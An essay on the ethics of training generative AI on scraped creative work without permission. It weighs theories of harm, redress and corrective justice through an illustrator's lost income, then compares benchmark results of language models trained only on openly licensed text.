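# Does it matter that an AI was built from wrongfully taken work if the harm would have happened anyway?

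## The question and the ideas it needs

Companies train generative AI systems on enormous collections of books, pictures, music and photographs. For much of this material, they never asked permission from the people who made it or appear in it. Some of those people now earn less because the systems compete with them, and many say that the companies took their work. Others often reply that these people would have lost the income anyway, since a system trained only on permitted material would have competed with them just as well. If so, it is unclear what the lack of permission adds to the complaint.

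The dispute raises an old question in moral and legal philosophy about whether a wrong calls for repair when the victim would have been no better off without it. A *taking* here is the use of someone's work, data or property without the permission that morality requires. People disagree about whether AI training is a taking at all, and about the importance of *provenance*, meaning where the training material came from and how the developer obtained it.

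### An illustrator and her baselines

Suppose an illustrator earns 40,000 a year. A company downloads her pictures from the web, along with millions of others, and uses them to train an image generator, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Clients begin to use the generator for jobs they used to send her, and her income falls to 25,000. Suppose also that the company could have trained a generator on licensed pictures alone, and that this generator would also have reduced her income to 25,000.

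How much did the taking cost her? The answer depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which one compares her actual situation.

| Baseline | Income on the baseline | Actual income | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image generator | 40,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| A licensed generator without her pictures | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| A licensed generator that paid her a fee of 50 | 25,050 | 25,000 | 50 |

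A company that paid 50 to each of a million contributors would spend 50 million, though a fee of 50 may look insulting beside a loss of 15,000.

Her loss also depends on timing, because licensing takes a while. Suppose the licensed generator would have reached the market a year after the scraped one did. Until then she would still have earned 40,000, so the taking cost her 15,000 that year. From the second year on it costs her nothing, because the licensed generator would have arrived by then. Over ten years, she loses 150,000 compared with having no generator at all, and 15,000 compared with a delayed licensed generator, plus 50 if its developer would have paid her.

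The illustrator's 37.5 per cent fall in income is steep but within the range that real creators report. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, covered in The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, 9.3 per cent of respondents reported losing between 10 and 50 per cent of their income to generative AI, and another 2.7 per cent reported losing more than half. In a later survey of about 300 visual creators, described in Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22 per cent said that generative AI had lowered their income in the past year. Kim, Jin and Lee, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a platform where illustrators post their work. After an AI launch, illustrators' posts drew fewer bookmarks, and the illustrators whose subjects had seen the largest influx of AI pictures cut their uploads more than the others did. This evidence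 is relevant, at most, to the baseline with no generator. It can't be used to work out how much of the fall a generator trained on permitted pictures would have caused anyway.

### The sceptical argument

Someone who thinks the taking makes no moral difference to what the company owes can put the case in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A wrongdoer owes redress only for harm.
2. The taking made no difference to the harm.
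3. So the developer owes no redress for the taking.

*Redress* is whatever a wrongdoer owes a victim because of the wrongful act, including money, the return of property or an apology. The sceptic can consistently accept that the illustrator's loss is serious, that society should help her, and even that the company behaved badly.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that an act which makes no difference to a harm did not cause it. Some theories of causation reject this assumption, and language models trained only on permitted text are a better test case for those theories.

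Whether the second premise is true depends on the baseline. It is true if the baseline is a licensed generator without her pictures. It is false if that generator would have paid her, though only by 50, and false by 15,000 if the taking brought the loss forward by a year. The illustrator would presumably prefer a baseline with no generator, which makes the premise false by 15,000 every year. The sceptic can fairly reply that this baseline measures what image generators did to her, while her complaint is about the taking. Image generators would still have existed without the taking, unless nobody could have built a competitive one from permitted material. Whether anyone could have is an empirical matter, which is one reason the quality of models trained only on permitted material bears on a moral question.

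### Harm and wrong

On the standard account of harm, which Hanna (2015) sets out in *Harm*, an event harms a person overall if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world is, roughly, how things would have gone with the event removed and as little else changed as possible. Carlson (2018) gives the same account for benefits, with the comparison reversed. How much the scraping harmed the illustrator therefore depends on what the company would have done otherwise. It might have bought licences, waited a year, or dropped the project and left the market to a competitor with cleaner data, and each alternative gives a different amount of harm.

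The definition has a well-known problem. One man breaks another's nose while a second attacker stands ready to do the same a moment later. The victim would have had a broken nose either way, so by this definition the punch did him no harm overall, which is hard to believe. Such cases involve *overdetermination* in a broad sense, meaning that an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, so removing one would not have prevented it. The illustrator's case looks similar if a licensed generator was about to arrive, because the income would have been lost either way.

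Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, raises a more radical objection. According to the abstract of *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026), he argues that the definition fails in most ordinary cases, not just odd ones, because it is usually neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. If he is right, this also weakens the sceptic's case, because "the taking made no difference" is a claim about what would have happened, and there may be no fact that makes it true. This helps the illustrator less than she might hope, since her claim that "the taking cost me 15,000" has the same problem.

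A *wrong* is something else, the breach of a duty to a particular person, whether or not that person ends up worse off. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, gives examples of each without the other. If I step on your foot in order to save a child's life, I hurt you and do you no wrong. If I scroll through your phone while you are out of the room and you never find out, I wrong you and leave you no worse off. Lambrecht then distinguishes two models of what creates a claim to redress:

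- On the *injury-based* model (Lambrecht's "wrongful injury claim"), a person has a claim to redress for a wrongful act if and only if she experiences an injury that results from the act.
- On the *wrong-based* model (the "wrongful action claim"), a person has a claim to redress for a wrongful act if and only if the act wrongs her.

Supporters of the wrong-based model deny the sceptic's first premise. Supporters of the injury-based model accept it, so they have to dispute the second premise if they want to help the illustrator.

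Lambrecht writes about historical injustice, above all slavery and the seizure of Indigenous land, where generations of later events make it doubtful that any particular old wrong caused any particular present disadvantage. On the injury-based model, that doubt is enough to put the whole claim in question, even when everyone agrees that the wrong took place and whom it wronged. Lambrecht finds this counterintuitive and takes it as a reason to prefer the wrong-based model. Part of this reasoning applies to AI. The illustrator is alive and her income fell within a few years, so there is no long history to trace, but although her work was plainly taken, it is still doubtful that the taking caused her loss. Someone who already believes that redress is about making up losses may not find the result counterintuitive.

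Lambrecht considers several other definitions of injury that might improve the injury-based model. On a *temporal* definition, an act injures someone who is worse off than before it. This makes the illustrator's earlier 40,000 the baseline, but it also holds the company responsible for everything else that happened in the meantime. The philosopher Lukas Meyer counts as injured those whom an act leaves below the level of well-being that a minimally good life requires. Lambrecht objects that stealing a bicycle rarely pushes anyone below that level, and the illustrator at 25,000 may be above it too. Elizabeth Harman, also a philosopher, defines harm by bad states such as pain, bodily damage or early death, and the theft of a bicycle need not cause such a state. That leaves a *moralised* definition, on which an act injures someone who is worse off than she ought to have been. If the company ought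 to have paid the illustrator, she is 50 short. But one has to know what the company owed her before applying this definition, so the finding of injury already depends largely on the wrong.

Neither model fixes the amount of redress. Lambrecht explicitly separates the question of what generates a claim from the question of how much the claim is worth. On the wrong-based model, the redress owed depends on what made the act wrong. Stealing a bicycle is wrong because it interferes with the owner's control of her property, so the thief must restore that control and cover the losses that continue the interference, such as the bus fares she paid in the meantime. In the illustrator's case, the act was presumably wrong because the company made a decision about her work that was hers to make. Redress might then mean deleting the copies, paying the fee, apologising or some mixture, and the sum could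 be small. Even if the sceptic is wrong about the first premise, the illustrator might have no claim to most of the 15,000.

Even if the illustrator would have said yes for 50, or for nothing, it doesn't follow that the company had, in effect, her permission. Lambrecht considers a similar argument that a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient in need of surgery violates no right, because the patient would have waived the right not to be cut open. The reply is that "she would have waived it" does not mean "she waived it", because the point of a right is that nobody else may decide for the person who holds it. This reply is stronger in the illustrator's case, because the company could have asked her, while the surgeon had no way of asking the patient.

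### Corrective justice and three remedies

Philosophers treat claims against a wrongdoer as a matter of *corrective justice*, which requires the wrongdoer to repair the wrong to the victim. *Distributive justice* concerns how a society shares out benefits and burdens. The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, who describes both in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* as forms of equality, but calculated differently.

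Aristotle holds that a just distribution is proportional to what each person contributed. If two partners put 300 and 100 into a venture and it yields 80, their just shares are 60 and 20. In his account, a judge correcting a wrong does not use such ratios. It makes no difference whether a good man defrauded a bad one or the reverse, because they are equals under the law and only the injury matters. Aristotle pictures a line cut into unequal parts. The judge removes the piece by which the longer part exceeds half the line and adds it to the shorter part. If two people hold 10 each and one takes 3 from the other, they end up with 13 and 7. The gap is 6, and the judge closes it by moving 3 back.

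Aristotle's comparison of a wrong to an unevenly divided line assumes that the victim's loss, the wrongdoer's gain and the thing taken are all the same segment, so a judge who moves it back has dealt with all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* points out that this fails where a thief has damaged what he stole, or where one person assaults another and there is no gain to hand back. Aristotle himself said that "gain" was not really the right word in cases of wounding. When pictures are copied, the loss, the gain and the thing taken are entirely different, so we have to say which one a remedy is based on.

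*Compensation* is payment measured by the victim's loss. For the illustrator that is 15,000 or 50 or nothing, with all the trouble about baselines. *Restitution* is the return of the thing taken. She never lost her pictures, only control over one use of them, so the nearest equivalent is for the company to delete its copies and perhaps the model too. *Disgorgement* means that the wrongdoer gives up what it gained, whatever the victim lost. (Lawyers use these words less tidily, and "restitution" in particular often covers both of the last two.)

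The U.S. Supreme Court recently explained how compensation and disgorgement differ in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The regulator sought more than 4.1 million dollars from a man who had run fraudulent schemes with cheap shares. He objected that nobody had shown that investors lost money, but the Court unanimously held that no such proof was needed. Damages are measured by the plaintiff's loss and disgorgement by the defendant's gain, and a person can be a victim entitled to that gain without losing any money. When a wrongdoer has profited and the victim is no poorer, a court has to choose between "two status quos". It can put the wrongdoer back where he started, or it can let him keep the profit because the victim's finances have not changed. Courts of equity, the branch of the English and American legal tradition that developed disgorgement, have generally preferred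 to take the profit away. In one of the precedents, a man who exhibited a Kentucky cave had to share his profits with a neighbour who had lost nothing.

The sceptic's first premise is therefore false as a general description of the law, at least in the United States. It may still be true in morals, and the ruling gives the illustrator only limited help. Disgorgement requires that the defendant invaded a legally protected interest, which AI developers deny doing. It also covers only net profits causally connected to the wrong. If a licensed generator would have sold just as well, the company can argue that it gained from the taking only the fees it avoided paying, 50 in her case, and any profit from reaching the market a year early. It therefore still matters what would have happened anyway, but to the company's finances instead of hers.

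The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to distinguish corrective justice from the pursuit of a fair distribution, using the example of Bill, who steals Alice's computer. First, Bill must return the computer even if Alice is richer than she deserves to be. Second, the computer must come from Bill, even if taking one from the still more undeservedly rich Charles would improve the overall distribution. Similarly, if the illustrator has a corrective claim, it is against the company that took her pictures, and neither her wealth nor the existence of richer companies affects it.

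von Platz and Reidy, in *The Structural Diversity of Historical Injustices*, add that repair aims at the moral relationship between the two parties, so money alone may fail to achieve it. Someone who collects on a hurricane policy has suffered a loss and nobody has wronged her. If a wrongdoer pays in the same spirit, the payment can itself be offensive, because it suggests that the victim was unlucky and nothing more. By that reasoning a fund that sent every affected illustrator 15,000 a year, without a word about permission, could more than cover the harm and still leave the wrong unrepaired.

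### Where holdings came from and where they end up

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether a distribution of property is just depends on how it came about, not on who has how much. He set out three principles. *Acquisition* governs how people come to own what nobody owned before, and *transfer* governs how they pass it on, such as by sale or gift. *Rectification* governs what must happen when someone has broken the rules of acquisition or transfer, such as by theft or fraud.

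*Present Payments, Past Wrongs*, an article in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, develops the strict version of the third principle. On this version, the wrongdoer owes the victim repair, others may force the wrongdoer to provide it, and nobody else owes anything. Taxing innocent people to compensate for someone else's theft would be a further injustice. The victim also decides when the matter is settled.

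How well Nozick's principle serves the illustrator depends on which of the article's two definitions of rectification we use. At the start, rectification means that the victim ends up no worse off than if the injustice had never occurred. Some pages later, it means restoring the level the victim enjoyed before the injustice. The two definitions give the same result in an ordinary theft, and writers on corrective justice easily switch between them. But they differ by 15,000 a year for the illustrator, who earned 40,000 a year before the taking and would have earned 25,000 without it. A libertarian who uses the first definition, which is the more careful one, largely grants the sceptic's first premise and can answer the second only with the fee and the early arrival.

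Nozick also saw that rectifying injustices case by case might be impossible once the history is lost. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he tentatively suggested a rule of thumb, that perhaps society should make the position of its worst-off group as good as possible. His reasons were that victims of injustice tend to do worse than they otherwise would, and that the worst-off group probably contains the most victims or their descendants. The proposal is surprising from a libertarian, and *Present Payments, Past Wrongs* rejects it because most of the people who paid would have wronged nobody. The passage of time raises a separate difficulty called *supersession*, the idea that changed circumstances can end a claim to get back what someone wrongly took.

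On views opposed to Nozick's, only the resulting distribution matters. A simple utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being and a simple egalitarian looks at how equal the shares are, and neither needs to know how the shares arose. The illustrator has 25,000 whether the company scraped her pictures or licensed other people's. Apart from the licence fees and their later effects, the two distributions are the same, so on these views they are equally just.

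People who hold such a view can accept the sceptic's premises and conclusion but think the conclusion is irrelevant. If a person who has lost more than a third of her income to a new technology has a claim on the rest of society, she has it whether or not the company asked permission to use her work. An illustrator who lost just as much, but whose pictures no company scraped, would have the same claim. A corrective claim gives that illustrator nothing, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks the lost income is what matters.

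Some theories of distributive justice are less indifferent to history. The American philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applied this principle to the public system of rules and not to particular transactions. A follower of Rawls could therefore want the law on training data to favour the worst-off and still insist that companies respect people's entitlements under the existing rules.

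### What training does with a picture

All of these views assume that the company took something, and whether it did depends partly on what training involves. The developer first copies the pictures and their captions onto computers it owns or rents. In the common method behind generators such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, a program then mixes random noise into a picture, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program measures the error and shifts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it produces, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a huge number of these steps over a huge number of pictures, the weights encode general regularities, such as how shadows fall or what watercolour looks like, and the generator can run without the pictures. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London,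 the judge accepted much the same account. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the judge's findings that development had involved storing copies and exposing the weights to them, but that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* records that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on what counts as an infringing copy. The weights can, however, retain features of particular pictures. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, the same judge found that early versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on pictures with watermarks, often reproduced the watermarks because the model had memorised features of its training pictures instead of generalising from them.

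## Image generators trained on scraped pictures: was anything wrongly taken?

Corrective justice requires repair only when somebody did wrong. The illustrator can show that a company copied her pictures without asking. But artists study and imitate each other's pictures without asking all the time, and mostly nobody minds. If training an image generator is no different, her claim against the company fails whatever baseline is used to measure her losses.

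### From the web to the generator

Many web pages attach a short description to each picture, for blind readers and search engines. LAION, a German non-profit, used crawlers, programs that go through the web automatically, to find pictures with such descriptions. According to *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty* (Jenkins, 2025), the crawlers made temporary copies of the pictures to analyse them. LAION then published billions of web addresses with the matching descriptions, but not the pictures themselves. Stability AI used this collection to train Stable Diffusion. When the German photographer Robert Kneschke demanded in 2023 that LAION remove his pictures, it replied that there was nothing to delete and asked him for 887 euros for making an unjustified claim.

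The artists' protest began in 2022. That August, Jason Allen won a fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made mostly with Midjourney, another generator. Artists flooded picture-sharing sites with messages against AI, some sites banned generated pictures, and three artists sued Stability AI. Others started treating their work with Glaze, a program that alters pictures so that models trained on them don't learn the artist's style. Meanwhile, users of Stable Diffusion had found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to their descriptions produced better fantasy scenes. Stability AI disabled this after he objected in public. He and other artists said interest in their commissioned work had fallen.

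### Goetze's case for theft

The philosopher Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, looks for a version of the artists' charge that holds up. An open letter from artists and journalists called the training "the greatest art heist in history", but no artist lost a picture. Generators do sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, though too rarely to support a charge against the whole technology. Imitating Rutkowski's style may well wrong Rutkowski, but many people use generators without imitating anyone in particular. Goetze concludes that the central charge is theft of labour, which happens in training, whatever users make afterwards. His argument runs roughly as follows:

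1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials she is free to use mixes her labour with them, and so owns the product.
3. Artists work on materials that are free to all, such as language, stories, techniques and works whose copyright has expired. So they own their pictures.
4. Nobody may use what another person owns to make something else without her permission.
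5. Developers used artists' pictures to make generators without permission, so they took them wrongfully.

The first two steps come from the English philosopher John Locke, who was thinking mainly of farming and physical goods. Goetze compares the developer to someone who bakes a cake with stolen grain. The baking is real work, but it doesn't give the baker a right to the grain.

Nozick doubted the second step. He asked whether, if I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I come to own the sea or have just wasted my juice. Goetze sets this problem aside. The fourth step is a bigger problem here, because a grain thief leaves the farmer with less grain, while the illustrator still has all her pictures. It also seems to imply that every art student who has learned from a living painter has done wrong. Goetze accepts that this looks like a dilemma: either much of art is theft or AI training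 isn't.

Goetze argues that all kinds of theft involve using a thing without the consent of someone who has a claim to it, even if the victim loses nothing. Using artists' work without asking treats them merely as means, in Kant's phrase, because it ignores their own desires and values. The artist Karla Ortiz said of her work in the training data that it "feels like my identity". Art students don't ask permission either, but Goetze says they don't have to, since artists share pictures on the understanding that other people will learn from them and take inspiration. No such understanding covered mass collection for training, which most artists knew nothing about, and he says that one has to ask when no accepted norm covers a use. He compares the artists to people who put personal details on Facebook to find their friends, and then discover that the company is using those details to aim advertisements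 at them.

This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it doesn't prove as much as Goetze needs. Search engines also copied the web on an enormous scale before there was a settled norm about it, and few artists call that theft. Perhaps that is because search engines send visitors to the artist, but then the explanation depends on benefit as well as permission. Norms also change. An illustrator who posts a picture in 2026 knows that crawlers copy pictures. If that knowledge counted as permission, developers could get permission by scraping for long enough. Goetze therefore has to say that artists must accept a use, not merely expect it.

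Goetze's argument also relies on artists losing work. Locke held that a person may take from the common stock only if "enough, and as good" remains for others. Pictures don't run out when someone learns from them, but Goetze uses Rawls to extend Locke's condition to opportunities. A generator draws on its whole training set and produces pictures much faster than human artists, who work from a few references at a time. It therefore takes opportunities from badly paid artists while large technology companies gain.

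This part of the argument fails if the loss would have come anyway. A generator trained on licensed pictures would work just as fast, and the illustrator would still be down to 25,000. Goetze comes close to granting the point when he says paying royalties would leave the unjust distribution in place. He also says in a footnote that a different kind of generator, trained on a smaller collection of permitted or public-domain pictures, would avoid the ethical faults of diffusion models. But if putting artists out of work is one of those faults, permission doesn't remove it, unless such a generator would be too weak to compete with them.

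Goetze's argument about self-respect is stronger. Rawls counted the social conditions that support self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes fairly. Goetze argues that companies damage those conditions when they disregard artists' wishes billions of times, because people's self-respect depends partly on the respect others show them. A developer that asked artists first would not have done this damage, even if they had lost just as much work to its generator.

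### The comparison with human learning

Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, says the central challenge is to find a right that lets creators restrict AI training without also restricting human learning. Shoemaker's *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024), which Bozenhard discusses, argues that no plausible theory of copyright contains such a right.

British and American copyright law rests on the theory that copyright encourages people to make things by stopping others from selling copies. An artist might complain that developers are free-riding, since they needed her pictures and paid her nothing. Shoemaker replies that a right against every profitable use of a work would be much more like a patent. To get a patent, an inventor must apply and show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. These conditions are strict because a patent restricts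 other people so much. But copyright comes automatically with any original drawing. If it were as restrictive as a patent, artists would need licences from everyone who had influenced them, and a struggling artist would probably pay far more than she received.

The other theory, from Kant and the French tradition, treats a book as its author's speech, so a publisher who prints it without permission makes her speak against her will. Shoemaker points out that training doesn't show anything to an audience, so it doesn't make anyone speak. A picture in the illustrator's style isn't her speech unless someone passes it off as hers. If she had a right to the style itself, human imitators would violate it too.

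The law could create a right against AI training without restricting human learning. Shoemaker thinks this would be ad hoc, because its only real purpose would be to protect artists from disruption, and weavers displaced by power looms had the same complaint. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, a law article, proposes such a right and justifies it by the ability of AI systems to process vast amounts of material. Scale can be a good reason to treat similar acts differently. For example, a city that records every face in every street needs a justification, while a passer-by who remembers a face does not. But a generator trained on licensed pictures processes them on a similar scale, so if scale matters because it threatens artists' income, it is a reason to restrict licensed generators too.

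Shoemaker's case rests partly on the claim that generating a picture involves no copying, but the crawler and the developer do make copies beforehand. Those copies hardly matter on the two theories just described, because nobody sells them or shows them to the public, but they matter a good deal on Goetze's view. Lambrecht's example of scrolling through someone's phone is relevant because it is a wrong unrelated to copyright. Shoemaker takes Goetze's complaint to be essentially about artists losing work, and so leaves Goetze's argument about consent largely unanswered.

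### McIntyre, and Bozenhard's objections

James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), as Bozenhard summarises it, accepts that people and machines both learn by extracting patterns from information, but offers two arguments for restricting only the machines.

Suppose that artists did have patent-like rights. When a student studies a picture, those rights conflict with the student's freedom of thought, which usually outweighs them. An AI model has no moral status and so no freedom of thought, so the artist's right still applies. If this works, Shoemaker's comparison with human learning is much weaker, because a theory of property need not distinguish people from machines if freedom of thought already does. McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, notes that international human rights law protects freedom of thought absolutely, and that this freedom includes a right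 not to be penalised for one's thoughts. A fee for having learned from a painting looks rather like such a penalty.

Developers can reply that they are people too. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defends people's freedom to analyse and build on information they have lawfully accessed. This seems weak as a defence based on freedom of *thought*, because engineers don't learn to paint in watercolour by training a generator. A more serious problem is that McIntyre ends up doubting whether creators have patent-like rights at all, and if they don't, there was no right for freedom of thought to outweigh.

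McIntyre prefers an analogy with galleries, which may let visitors in but forbid photography. In the same way, McIntyre argues, a website's owner may admit human readers but bar crawlers that collect training data. The argument doesn't require anyone to own a style or an idea, and it leaves visitors free to look and learn. Website owners can already ask crawlers to stay out through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, but Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) observe in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the file has no binding legal force.

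The gallery argument gives the right to whoever runs the site, who is often not the artist. McIntyre thinks artists can sometimes negotiate protection. Bozenhard objects that only a few famous artists have that leverage, and that the rest depend on galleries and platforms to be seen. He notes that Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who finds her clients on Instagram would have to give up those clients to keep her work out of the training data.

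Pictures also get copied to sites their creators don't control. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, points out that creators cannot opt out downstream copies of their work. Butterick, a writer and programmer, adds in *AI scraping & "publicly available web data"* that much of what is publicly available on the web was not put there by its author, and gives pirated copies of his own book as an example. So even if an illustrator bars crawlers from her own site, a developer may still train on copies of her pictures from other sites.

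Bozenhard instead proposes *inspirational responsibility*, the responsibility creators have for how they use other people's work. Someone who plagiarises deserves blame, for example, while James Joyce deserves praise for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*. An artist can also give reasons for borrowing a motif when asked. An AI model can't deserve blame or praise, or give such reasons, because it is not a person. Bozenhard argues that this difference matters morally because creative communities depend on inspirational responsibility to sustain attribution, originality and trust.

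This identifies a difference between human and machine learning, but it isn't clear that it gives artists a right to forbid machine learning. Developers are people, and we can ask them why they included a picture. Bozenhard considers a similar reply about objectionable training data, and says that responsibility may then be spread so widely that there is too much of it. That is a reason to sort out who is responsible for what, but not to give each artist a veto. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what property right could follow from his idea.

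### What permission protects

Much of the disagreement comes from treating permission only as a way to get paid, when people also use it to control what others do. The clearest cases are in medicine. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that an operation without adequately informed consent is impermissible even when it might benefit the patient, so consent protects something besides her health. Jenkins similarly distinguishes property in a work from an author's control over how she communicates it. When a politician plays a song at a rally without permission, the songwriter may lose no sales, but he still has a complaint about being made part of the campaign.

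Giving people control over how their work is used is also harder than paying them. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who agrees to let a company use recordings for audiobooks. Two problems would remain even if the actor were paid. The resulting model could produce hate speech or political endorsements in the actor's voice, uses the actor was never asked about. The actor also could not easily withdraw, because the recordings have already shaped the model's weights, and removing their influence may require retraining it.

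*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviews the rules on AI training and finds that they frame the problem almost entirely in economic terms. British law gives authors "moral rights", including the right to be named on their work and to object to certain distortions of it, but none of the instruments in the review applies such rights to training data. The review also notes that authors who have transferred their rights normally leave licensing to the new owner and may get nothing more from it. The licensed generator used as a baseline so far may therefore lack the artist's consent. If the illustrator sold her copyright to a publisher and the publisher licensed the pictures, the generator would be entirely legal even though she hadn't agreed to it.

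*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) reports what creative workers themselves want, based on Zoom interviews with 20 of them that lasted about an hour each. Seven were artists or designers, six were writers and seven were programmers or engineers. The researchers found them through personal contacts and Fiverr, a website for freelance work. Eight were freelancers and twelve were employees, and on average they were about 29 years old with five years of experience. Two of the researchers reviewed every interview together and sorted the answers into themes.

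Almost all the participants wanted companies to ask before training on their work. Those who didn't were employees who thought their work belonged to their employer. Everyone wanted payment, although many employees said their salary covered it as long as they stayed in the job. Some wanted credit, while others thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter, or that any credit should go to their company. A few objected to having their names attached to a model because they couldn't control what people would make with it.

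The interviews give mixed evidence on whether control matters apart from income. Participants were often comfortable with training on work they had produced for an employer, but not on their own projects. One designer said, "if it's about my personal projects, I would be mad", and payment might not resolve that kind of objection. But for several people, permission depended on their job prospects. A software engineer was fairly comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but expected to become much more reluctant if they could threaten his job. For him, the power to refuse was at least partly a way of protecting his income. That power can also mean little in practice, since employees doubted that they could say no to their own company.

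The sample is too small, and includes too many young people and programmers, to show how common these attitudes are among illustrators. But it does make it hard to claim that creative workers care only about money or only about control for its own sake.

### What follows if each author is right

If Goetze is right about consent, the company wronged the illustrator even if she would have lost the same 15,000 a year to a licensed generator. On the wrong-based model, the company would then owe her redress. The lost 15,000 falls under his other complaint, which is about unjust distribution.

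If Shoemaker is right and no wrong outside copyright remains, most of the sceptic's argument is unnecessary. The illustrator could still ask the public for help, as one of many workers displaced by a machine. Shoemaker recommends a large expansion of public funding for the arts. A developer that trained on pirated copies might still have done wrong in obtaining them.

On McIntyre's gallery argument, who has a claim depends little on who lost what. Suppose two illustrators have each lost 15,000, and one has her own website that bars crawlers while the other has an Instagram page. A developer that ignored the bar wronged the first illustrator. If Meta trained on the second illustrator's Instagram pictures, it wronged nobody on this argument, because it was the proprietor of the site. Where a developer scrapes a photo agency's site against the agency's wishes, the agency has the primary claim,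 and whether the photographers get a share depends on their contracts.

Bozenhard's idea currently helps the illustrator least, because without a defined right no one can tell what a developer would owe her. It also gives little reason to object to scraping in particular. A generator trained entirely on licensed pictures is no more able to answer for its borrowings than Stable Diffusion is, so if that is the fault, buying licences would not have corrected it.

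## Meta's Llama and models trained only on permitted text: would the harm have come anyway?

Suppose Goetze is right and the companies wronged the people whose work they used without asking. The sceptic can accept this and still insist that those people would have lost the income anyway. But "anyway" can mean at least three things:

- The same developer could have built much the same system from permitted material.
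- Another developer would have done the same thing.
- One person's work made no measurable difference to the system.

Any of these can be true when the others are false. A language model may badly need novels but be no worse if any one novel is left out. A company that can't build a good system from permitted material may have several rivals just as willing to copy without asking.

### Models trained only on open text

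In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether permitted text is enough to train a language model. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, Wikipedia and old books. All of it was meant to be out of copyright or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. They left out works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation. They also rejected several sources because of *licence laundering*, where someone who doesn't hold the rights reposts a work under a free licence.

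Cleaning reduced the collection to about 1.8 terabytes. The researchers then trained two language models called Comma, each with seven billion *parameters* (weights). One model processed a trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the other processed two trillion. There wasn't enough text, so the first model processed many of the sources six times, and the second processed some as many as 16 times.

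The table compares the Comma models with models of about the same size that other developers trained on unlicensed text. The average covers 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Model | Training text | Tokens (trillions) | Average | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | Open | 1 | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
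| Llama 1 | Unlicensed | 1 | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | Open | 2 | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | Unlicensed | 2 | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unlicensed | 36 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Models trained on open text were about as good as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 when given the same amount of training. They were better at exam questions and much better at coding, but clearly worse on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training text, the Common Pile, contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

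Qwen3, a Chinese model, is far ahead. The researchers warn that they can't reliably compare models with such different training budgets, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance is lost by training only on permitted text. Some of it may still be due to a shortage of open text. At the paper's conversion rate, the cleaned collection comes to roughly 460 billion tokens, and a developer would have to go through it 78 times to train for as long as Qwen3 did. The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But Qwen3 8B was already a small model when it came out in 2025, and none of the openly trained models comes near the leading systems of late 2026, which are much stronger than Qwen3 8B.

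Open text looks somewhat weaker in comparisons with equal training budgets than it does in the table. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on 28 billion tokens each, changing only the source of the text. The model trained on the Comma mixture averaged 40.8, against 43.7 for one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found that models trained on the Comma mixture or another open collection, Common Corpus, scored below those trained on any curated collection with mixed or unspecified licensing, at every model size. Models trained on a third permissively licensed collection, MixtureVitae, nearly matched those trained on a version of FineWeb on average, but almost entirely because of two of the 11 tests. On the other nine, they trailed by 0.59 to 0.64. The paper concludes that licensing alone doesn't predict performance, because filtering,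 scale and the mixture of sources matter too.

More recent open models have been small. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters. It did better than other open models of its size but worse than the Comma models and the models the paper calls "risky". Open text is also much scarcer outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) presents the largest open collection in German, but its 154.56 billion tokens are less than half a per cent of what Qwen3 processed.

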